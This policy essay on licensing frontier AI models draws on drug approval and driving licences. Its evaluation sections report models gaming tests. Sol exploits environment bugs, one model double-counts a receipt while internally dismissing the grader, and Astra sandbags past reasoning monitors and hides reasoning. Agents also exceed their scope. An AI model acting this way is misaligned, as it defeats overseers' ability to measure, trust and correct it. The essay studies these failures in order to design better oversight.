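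Models can also behave worse in tests than in real work, so the authority can't correct for the error simply by demanding a margin of safety. In a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, six models respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of the test runs, but they often guessed the purpose wrongly. When they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample, but the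 results suggest that an honest applicant could lose a license because its model misunderstood the test.

### Three readings of one model

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, met a related problem in June 2026. It gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, and calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. This is the model's 50 percent time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depends on what METR does with those attempts:

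| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

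A law might require a license for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. Sol would be exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. Because the applicant carries the burden of proof, the authority might use the upper end of the interval instead. The upper end is 40 hours under METR's usual method, exactly the threshold, and 11,400 hours with the cheating attempts discarded. The second figure is more than five years of full-time work, and it mainly reflects how few long tasks had usable data left.

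The authority should not use a number this unstable to decide whether a model is safe enough. It could reasonably use the number to choose which models to examine more closely, if the law fixed the scoring method in advance and required the highest of the three readings. Examining a model unnecessarily would take some of the developer's time, which is less serious than letting a dangerous model skip the examination. The authority should record the cheating separately, because it is a failure of conduct and can also be evidence of skill. Finding a hole in a test environment is similar to finding one in a company's network.

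### Realistic and unannounced tests

The obvious remedy is to make the test indistinguishable from real work. An examiner could send test tasks through an ordinary customer account, mixed with everyday requests, without telling the developer when. This would also prevent the developer from preparing a special version for the test.

Realism reduces open suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that when AISI tested the model using new methods of this kind, it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8 percent of runs. But when AISI showed Opus 5 pairs of real records and synthetic copies and asked it to tell them apart, the model was right 95 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model might use this ability only when asked, but examiners cannot assume so.

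OpenAI's simulation of Codex work was harder to spot. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected for a perfect copy. But starting from real tasks, as OpenAI did, is much easier for office work than for an attack on a power station. High-stakes scenarios differ from everyday requests in their subject, however careful the details. OpenAI also warns, according to Infobae, that newer models may recognize a setting as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

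### Examining the model's internal state

If a model's answers don't mention that it may be in a test, an examiner can look for signs of awareness in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six open-weight models using a probe, a simple formula that scores activations as more test-like or more like real use. At its best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 for every model on a standard measure of how well it separates the two kinds of prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores hardly predicted which answers did. An examiner who counts only written signs of awareness will therefore miss some of the information in the activations.

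A score of 0.7 is far too low for deciding anything about a single run. Given one test prompt and one real conversation chosen at random, the probe would rank them in the wrong order about three times in ten.

Anthropic has a more ambitious tool that translates activations into short descriptions. On an early version of Opus 5, it found apparent reasoning about a grader during an expense audit whose instructions didn't mention grading. In its visible reasoning, the model planned to note an overlap between two charges. But the translated activations included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", and the final report counted a receipt twice without a note. An examiner would want findings like this, but the translation is itself a model's output and may be wrong.

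Researchers can also suppress the internal signs that a model is aware of being tested and see whether its behavior gets worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misbehavior, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. That could mean the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. It could also mean that the model recognizes malicious requests partly by noticing that something seems staged, in which case the experiment removed a useful skill.

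cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a fair complaint about a later card. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. It gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. A license application should have to include that comparison. The authority would also need access to the model's parameters to check it, which outside testers often lack.

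### Reading the written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given this reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only the model's actions. The reasoning is especially useful for detecting sandbagging, which is hard to distinguish from real inability using actions alone.

This evidence has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Much of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, which looks innocent, and most of the gap closed when it reasoned at length. In a few tests, though, it gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra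 could underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it.

OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. The company has not established why Astra controls its reasoning so well, but the increase in control coincided with a growing ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning. If that ability keeps growing, monitors will have less written reasoning to check.

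If a model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive, the examiner has strong evidence against the applicant, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence in the applicant's favor. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly treats visible mentions of a test as only a lower bound on a model's awareness of it. A license could also protect this evidence by forbidding developers to penalize suspicious reasoning during training, since a model might respond by hiding the reasoning and keeping the behavior. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training.

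### Watching the system in real use

Volkswagen's cheating showed up in how its cars performed on the road, and records of real use are the most direct check on whether a test predicted anything. OpenAI used such records to discover that its warnings test had made six models look worse than they were. METR argues that tests before release cannot show whether a model has become better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. It found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could be more worried by a later model with a much cleaner record.

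Observation may reveal a serious violation only after someone has been harmed, and ruling out rare failures takes a great many tasks. If a system completes *n* independent tasks without a serious violation, the authority can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks without a violation, and a monitor that misses no violations. Those tasks also have to resemble the ones that matter, because even a million routine software updates reveal little about what the security agent does when every permitted way to complete its task fails.

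Evaluation awareness persists even in real use. In OpenAI's November study, the models mentioned a test in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. A model that mistakes real use for a test may be careless with real data, so developers should probably train models to treat consequences as real when in doubt.

### Secret tests and the right to contest them

If an authority publishes its tests, developers may train for them, even unintentionally, because questions and answers posted online end up in training data. After Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material. It built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol, so leaked answers did not explain its lead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had reached some answers on a web-search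 test in unintended ways, but correcting for this lowered its score only from 83.97 percent to 83.73. Neither company could have known without checking that the effect was small, and a leak would matter more in a conduct examination, where a model that knows the expected behavior can display it just for the test.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A company that loses a launch because of a secret test cannot point out that the test was faulty, and tests of AI systems often are. Some of AISI's July runs had a faulty prompt, and OpenAI's warnings test misled many of the models that took it. Secret standards are worse than secret questions because the applicant cannot even prepare, and the White House has not published its framework for frontier models.

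The authority could publish the required conduct, the scoring method, the pass mark and some retired tests, while writing new, secret questions for each examination. An applicant who failed would get the full records of the failed runs and could challenge them before reviewers who do not work for the authority. The authority would then retire those questions, since the developer could train on them. This is expensive, because every appeal uses up tests that took experts weeks to build. The law should also give the authority a right to publish its conclusions, including its reasons for a refusal, without the applicant's permission. METR could release its findings on Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had approved the text, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

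## What drug approval offers as a model

Drug regulators also have to use a trial on a few thousand people to predict how a drug will affect millions. Since 1938, US law has required drug makers to give the FDA evidence that a drug is safe before selling it. "An FDA for AI" has become the usual shorthand for licensing powerful AI systems. The comparison is much more useful for deciding who has to prove safety, and when, than for deciding what to test.

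### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound on cells and animals. These studies are usually small but must give detailed information on doses and toxicity, according to UF Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*. The company then applies to the FDA for permission to test the drug in people, submitting the animal results, manufacturing details, the trial plan and information about the researchers. The agency has 30 days to review the application and can stop a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. A separate ethics board checks that participants give informed consent.

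Trials in people have three phases before approval. These figures come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients:

| Phase | Typical participants | Typical length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find out how much of the drug people can tolerate | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Collect more safety data and plan the large trial | About 33% |
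| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Find out whether the drug helps, and look for less common side effects | 25 to 30% |

The last success rate is probably too low. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites research that puts it at 46 to 63 percent. Across all phases, *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an analysis of the years 2006 to 2015 in which 9.6 percent of the drugs that entered human trials eventually won approval. Many of the drugs that failed were not dangerous. In a review of 640 phase 3 trials, more than half of the failures occurred because the drug did not work well enough. An AI license that covered only safety would therefore not have to reject nine in ten applicants.

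If the trials succeed, the company applies to sell the drug. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists takes about 6 to 10 months to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. The decision can differ from one use to another. In the early 1960s the FDA kept thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects, off the US market. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacists and patients register and that women who could become pregnant take regular pregnancy tests.

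The approved label states the use, the dose and the known dangers. It restricts the company's advertising more than it restricts doctors, who may prescribe the drug for other purposes. After sales begin, the company has to report serious side effects, and the FDA can demand stronger warnings or withdraw its approval.

### How the burden of proof moved

In 1937 a US company dissolved an effective antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison also used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), a law article by Andrew Tutt, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for frontier models, both retell this story and propose drug-style approval for AI.

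Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. But according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, so an overworked examiner could let a dangerous drug through by doing nothing. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence for the drug more anecdotal than clinical. She kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. By 1962, news had reached the United States that thousands of children abroad had been born with missing or shortened limbs.

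In 1962 Congress amended the drug law so that a company could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had not objected. The company now needed the FDA's explicit approval, and the agency had 180 days to decide. The amendments also required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. Until then, they had only had to submit evidence of safety.

Kelsey's refusal had not protected everyone. The old law let doctors give patients an unapproved drug as long as they called it an experiment, and the company had supplied thalidomide to 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 people in the United States took it, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and the FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants. An AI law that controlled sales but ignored testing and internal use would have a similar gap.

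Congress also told the FDA to check the effectiveness of drugs already on the market that it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. The agency eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. An AI licensing law would need a comparable rule for models already in use, or the oldest and least tested systems would escape it.

### What the trials missed with Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis, won approval under the stricter system in 1999. Its main advantage over older drugs was being gentler on the stomach. Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Serious injuries to the stomach and gut were about half as common with Vioxx, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But 0.5 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients.

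The trial had no placebo group, so this difference could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The researchers favored the second explanation. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the timeline. The FDA received the results in June 2000, and the label carried a warning from April 2002. In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found that Vioxx increased the risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

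By then more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. The placebo trial had found 16 additional heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, which could mean 1.3 million worldwide, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*. That estimate is probably too high, because it simply multiplies the two numbers, and many people took the drug for much less time than the trial patients did.

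The design of the early trials also largely excluded patients with heart disease, the people at greatest risk. But *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 68.8 percent of older patients taking arthritis medicine in Western Australia in 2000 were also taking medicine for cardiovascular disease. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested a security agent only on tidy, well-documented networks and then sold it to hospitals with twenty-year-old computers.

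Reports from doctors were slow to reveal the danger because heart attacks are common among older people, and one in a 70-year-old with arthritis gave doctors little reason to suspect the drug. Thalidomide caused birth defects so unusual that doctors looked for a cause. More than 90 percent of serious drug reactions may go unreported. Harm from AI could be just as hard to recognize, since a company that already has several break-ins a year might not suspect that an AI agent caused another.

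### Approving changes in advance

An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, but a software maker may want to change its product every month. The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that use AI. In December 2022 Congress gave it clear authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they could bring. The maker can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan.

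Suppose a company sells software that finds possible tumors in lung scans and wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan would state which images the company will use and how accurate the new version has to be. The company can release the new version if it meets that standard. The plan does not cover a version that falls short or one meant to diagnose heart disease.

An AI licensing authority could adopt the same method. For the security agent with the two unexplained probes, it might approve monthly retraining on newly published software flaws, as long as the agent's rate of scope violations stayed within a fixed limit in repeated tests. Giving the agent the ability to send email would need a new application. The method works less well for frontier models because retraining for one purpose can change other abilities. The plan should therefore require the developer to test dangerous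 abilities that the retraining was not meant to change, and to stop the release if any of them improves.

A series of approved changes can also add up to a very different product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a modification of an airplane it had first certified in 1967. Two of the new planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system that earlier 737s did not have repeatedly pushed the nose down. An authority could reduce this risk by requiring a full examination after a fixed period, even if every update had been small.

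### Two plans for approving AI

Tutt proposed a federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before they could be sold. A company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that there were satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. He compared machine-learning systems to modern drugs because people cannot reliably predict the effects of either without careful trials. Even the engineers who built Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, could only guess why it had answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities.

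He wanted a single agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an airplane, and two separate regulators could treat it inconsistently. The agency could begin by classifying algorithms and setting standards, make companies disclose how the riskier ones worked, and require approval only for the most dangerous.

Tutt argues mainly from the FDA's history. The FDA gained its powers after disasters, so he thinks Congress should create an AI agency before one happens. His argument for acting early is persuasive, since experts need years to develop good tests. The history is weaker evidence that approval does more good than harm, because patients who died waiting for a useful drug are much harder to count than the children poisoned in 1937.

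*Certified Safe* covers only frontier models and takes most of its procedure from the FAA's certification of new airplane designs. A developer would need permission before starting any training run above a high compute threshold. In its application, the developer would predict how the model's abilities would develop and show that it could protect the model from theft. During training, the developer and the regulator would write a list of safety requirements and agree on an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results. If the results were satisfactory, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions of release, much like a drug's label.

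For the security agent, the two sides might agree in advance that the 500 simulated runs in its safety case will test whether it stays within the customer's network.

The hardest part is writing a complete list of experiments, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges. In a drug trial, researchers can count deaths and hospital visits from any cause, so they may discover a harm that nobody expected. AI experiments usually reveal only the failures that their designers thought of. An authority could partly make up for this by letting skilled testers use the system freely for several weeks to look for anything alarming.

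*Certified Safe* supports its choice of model with the FAA's safety record, citing only two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and an AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to delegate in a similar way.

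### What transfers to AI

| Feature of drug approval | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The maker supplies the evidence | Yes | The developer knows the system best and controls access to it |
| A few people use the product before many do | Mostly | A developer can limit access to a hosted system, but cannot choose whom the system affects |
| Independent experts review the results | Yes | The authority can repeat tests on an exact copy of the model |
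| Companies report harm after sale | Yes | Logs can record what a system did, whereas a doctor has to suspect the drug |
| Approval covers one stated use | Only for narrow products | The same general model can write a letter or attack a network |
| The product stays the same | No | Developers change the model, its tools and its instructions |
| Trial patients represent later users | Only partly | Some later users will search for ways to cause harm |
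| Harm falls mainly on the person who takes the product | No | A break-in or an engineered disease hurts strangers |

The last difference is who bears the risk of a trial. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take a risk, and a toxic drug normally injures only them. The project maintainer whom AISI's agents tried to deceive in July 2026 had not agreed to be involved. Early trials of a dangerous AI system therefore need both a small number of users and strong barriers around the system.

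Drug trials can reveal unwanted effects because a pill can't recognize a trial and act differently, whereas some AI models can. But AI trials have the advantage that researchers can restart a system from the same state and change a single condition, while drug researchers can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. AI researchers could also give an agent to half of a group of willing customers and compare the number of break-ins between the two halves. Without such a comparison, a company might blame a rise in break-ins on a bad year, much as researchers credited naproxen with preventing heart attacks when patients taking Vioxx had more of them than patients taking naproxen.

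Narrow systems, such as the medical tools the FDA already clears, fit the drug model better. A tool that only reads lung scans has one use, an identifiable group of patients, and results that doctors can check.

### Approving a harmful system or delaying a good one

Wiedemann (2026), writing in a German journal on prescribing, describes two kinds of error a regulator can make. Requirements that are too strict delay treatments that patients urgently need, and approval that comes too early lets ineffective or harmful drugs reach the market. Stricter tests usually reduce the second error and increase the first.

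For decades the FDA generally expected two successful phase 3 trials, because a useless drug can succeed in one by luck. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach phase 3 and half of them work. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial, while a useful one might have a 90 percent chance.

| Requirement | Useless drugs that pass | Useful drugs that pass |
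|---|---|---|
| One trial | 500 × 0.025 = about 12 | 500 × 0.9 = 450 |
| Two trials | 500 × 0.025² = about 0.3 | 500 × 0.9² = 405 |

The second trial screens out about 12 useless drugs but also 45 useful ones, and it takes time and money. According to BioPharma Dive, the FDA's leaders announced in February 2026 that one trial would generally be enough, arguing that better methods had made the second unnecessary. Former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

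For an AI system, the cost of delay could be easier to estimate than the harm. Suppose that the security agent would bring its customers $20 million of benefit a month for two years. After the company's own tests, there is still a 2 percent chance that it will cause a disaster costing $10 billion. A six-month review would detect 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly refuse 5 percent of safe ones. On average:

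- harm prevented = 0.02 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $160 million
- benefit lost to delay = 6 × $20 million = $120 million
- benefit lost to wrong refusals = 0.98 × 0.05 × 18 × $20 million = about $18 million

The review prevents $160 million of harm and costs about $138 million, so it is barely worthwhile. If the disaster would cost only $5 billion, the review prevents $80 million of harm and is not worth the wait. If the authority could do equally good work in two months, the review would cost about $62 million and be worthwhile in both cases. Hiring enough examiners to finish quickly may therefore matter as much as setting the right standard.

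The 2 percent is the weakest number in this example because no AI system has yet caused a disaster on this scale, whereas drug regulators can base such estimates on thousands of earlier drugs. If the real chance were 0.2 percent, the six-month review would cost far more than it saved, and if it were 10 percent, the review would clearly be justified. The calculation also counts a dollar of lost benefit and a dollar of harm as equal, even though the benefit goes to paying customers and the harm falls on people who had no say.

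Public pressure can make a regulator too cautious or too lenient. After thalidomide, the public wanted more caution. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental drugs. The agency later created a faster route for serious illnesses, which lets it approve a drug on early signs of benefit while the company completes further trials. Dying patients can reasonably accept more risk for themselves, but the case for a similar shortcut is weaker for AI systems that could harm the public, because an AI company's customers cannot accept that risk on everyone else's behalf.

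### The 2026 dispute over an "FDA for AI"

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, compared checking new AI models to the FDA's approval of drugs. In July Sriram Krishnan, the president's departing AI adviser, rejected the idea, saying "There will not be an FDA for AI." He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

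Weeks earlier, the government had made Anthropic pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Krishnan's objection to bureaucracy is reasonable, but these interventions show that companies can face delays even without a licensing agency. A published procedure with a deadline might give companies more certainty.

Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for safety reviews in 2023, renewed his case for testing before release in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* (2026). He wants mandatory tests by independent experts, perhaps modeled on how the FDA weighs risks and benefits. He was responding to a proposal from Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, under which companies would at first voluntarily share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before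 its developer could release it in the United States. That requirement would be close to a license.

In October Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called for companies to prove their systems safe to a federal regulator. He said that convincing the FDA takes "about $1 billion worth of work" and that AI should have at least a similar process, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Estimates that large usually include the cost of drugs that failed.

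Alan al-Qareh, a writer on AI, objected in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for AI: Is It a Workable Idea?* (2026) that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while a model is out of date in six months. He would require companies to buy insurance instead. If he is right about the six months, a six-month review would amount to a ban. But most of the ten years goes to research and trials, not to the FDA's final review. AI tests can also be faster than drug trials, because an examiner can run thousands of them at once, whereas patients have to take a drug for months before its effects appear. But fast tests cannot reveal harm that develops slowly, as the danger of Vioxx did.

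Speed also depends on how Congress writes the law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval scheme for AI would be more flexible than earlier ones because Congress could let the agency write and revise the detailed rules. That is plausible only if the agency can change its tests quickly, but this freedom would also let a new administration quickly weaken them.

A draft bill that Anthropic presented to lawmakers in October would give the government less power than Hinton wants. The government could block a model if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* (2026). The company would have to test the model, but the government would need grounds to stop it, so the company could usually release a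 model whose test results were inconclusive. In that respect the bill is closer to the drug law of 1938 than to that of 1962.

The most serious objection is that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body to handle. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan and co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies rather than models, argues this in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026). He also thinks such a body would hold too much power and attract political pressure from both the industry and its opponents. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* raises the related concern that companies could capture the regulator or turn approval into "check-box certification".

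Ball would require companies to be open about the most serious risks, pay government specialists to test for threats to national security, and have private organizations such as METR and Apollo Research verify companies' safety claims. These measures could start sooner than licensing could. But a verifier that finds a problem cannot stop the release unless someone gives it that power, and one that depends on AI companies for income or access may hesitate to criticize them.

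The FDA regulates products as different as cancer drugs and breakfast cereal by assigning them to separate groups of specialists. This only partly answers Ball's objection, because a single AI model can raise biological, cyber and other risks. A license could cover a short list of catastrophic dangers and leave matters such as biased hiring or bad medical advice to existing agencies. Biologists and computer security experts would each judge the dangers in their own field, and the model would have to pass every test. This would make the task manageable, but the authority would still need a way to add dangers to the list, since the next serious one may not be on it.

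## What driver and vehicle licensing offer as a model

The other usual comparison for an AI license is with road traffic, where "vehicle licensing" can mean a driving test for a person, design approval for a type of car, or a permit for a self-driving car. The permit has to cover both driving and design, because the car is also the driver.

In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model. The authority has examples of the car tested, and the maker must then keep building cars that match them. In the United States, makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls. Only the European procedure is a license in the sense proposed for AI. Neither procedure was meant to assess driving skill, because a human driver was expected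 to provide it.

### Why a short test is enough for people

Britain's practical driving test takes about 40 minutes. The candidate reads a number plate from 20 meters away, then drives with an examiner, partly without turn-by-turn instructions. A candidate can pass with up to 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious one.

A driving test is almost worthless as a statistical sample. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used figures showing that US drivers had about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly one every 530,000 miles. Someone who crashed a thousand times as often would still have about a 97 percent chance of completing a 15-mile test without a crash.

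The driving test works because the examiner already knows a great deal about any human candidate. She can assume that someone who can read a number plate can also recognize a pedestrian, a dog or a person pushing a bicycle, but she could not assume this of software. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software had classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*.

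A driving examiner doesn't need to test whether the candidate wants to avoid a crash, because the candidate will be in the car and doesn't want to get hurt. The candidate also has common sense from years of living among other people. For example, a driver who has just hit someone knows without being taught that he must find out where the person is before he moves the car.

An AI agent may have none of these qualities, or one without the others. GPT-6 Astra could consider its scope in writing and still attack a target outside it, which a locksmith would rarely do. An examiner of AI systems therefore has to test many things that a driving examiner can assume. Experience with earlier models might eventually justify some assumptions, but a new training method could make them wrong.

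### Graduated licenses

New drivers crash most often in their first months of driving alone. New Zealand introduced a graduated license in 1987 to deal with this, and every US state now has some version. A learner first drives only with an experienced adult. An intermediate license then allows driving alone, though usually not late at night or with several teenage passengers. These limits end after a set period or at a certain age.

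A 2011 Cochrane review by Kelly Russell and colleagues found that overall crash rates among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15 percent in the first year of a graduated licensing program. But in *JAMA* the same year, Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall reported that strong US programs were associated with a 26 percent lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and a 12 percent higher rate among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may have avoided the restrictions by waiting until 18 to get a license, and so started driving with less practice.

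An authority could widen an AI agent's powers in a similar way. For the imaginary security agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Propose actions, each of which a person approves or rejects | Its proposals stay within scope, including when the permitted methods fail |
| Restricted | Make changes that staff can undo, on a few networks, while staff are watching | It stays within scope without approval, and its reports match the logs |
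| Intermediate | Work at any hour, but ask before irreversible changes | It asks when it should, and staff stop it promptly in unannounced drills |
| Full | Act alone on anything within its scope | It keeps these powers only while its record remains good |

One weakness of the comparison is that teenagers become better drivers by driving, whereas a model with fixed parameters does not improve between stages. The stages still limit the damage the model can do and give the authority time to learn about it. If the developer retrains the model, some of that knowledge becomes out of date, and the new version should probably go back a stage.

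Risk also rises when a learner moves up to a fuller licence. Learner drivers rarely crash while an adult supervises them, but they crash much more often once they drive alone. An AI agent that has only made proposals has had no chance to ignore a refusal, so a clean record at the learner stage is poor evidence for granting it full powers.

### California's permits

California has the most developed license for a machine that acts by itself in public. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for a deployment permit, which lets it sell rides or cars to the public. Rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*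 (2026).

Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying to deploy self-driving cars must pay $3,275 and describe a safety case, which the department may show to outside experts. The company must also report its test miles, collisions, hard braking and system failures. It certifies for itself that the cars meet federal standards, as is usual in the United States, but it may not deploy them until the department is satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk.

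The 50,000 miles are only an initial screen. A car that completed them without a crash would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that it crashes less than once every 17,000 miles, and that limit is about thirty times the human rate of reported crashes. Most of the evidence that the car is safe therefore has to come from the safety case.

The company must also define an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car can drive itself, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside the approved area. This domain is much like an AI agent's scope, but it is easier to enforce because a car can check its position on a map, while an agent may have trouble telling whether a server belongs to its customer.

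A permit holder needs new approval before it adds a new area, type of road or hours of operation, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For an ordinary car, these changes also require another 25,000 test miles. An ordinary software update is not on the list. This may be tolerable for cars, since the task stays the same, but an AI license that copied the list would let a developer keep its permit after replacing the model.

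Some of California's other conditions would suit AI agents almost unchanged. A driverless-car company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and tell its cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. A hospital that finds a stranger's agent in its network would also benefit from being able to call someone who can stop it. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can send the manufacturer a notice, which it must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

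### The suspension of Cruise

In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On October 2 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled over as it was designed to do, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. Very few human drivers would have moved the car at that point.

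The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that a bad internet connection may have kept some regulators from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

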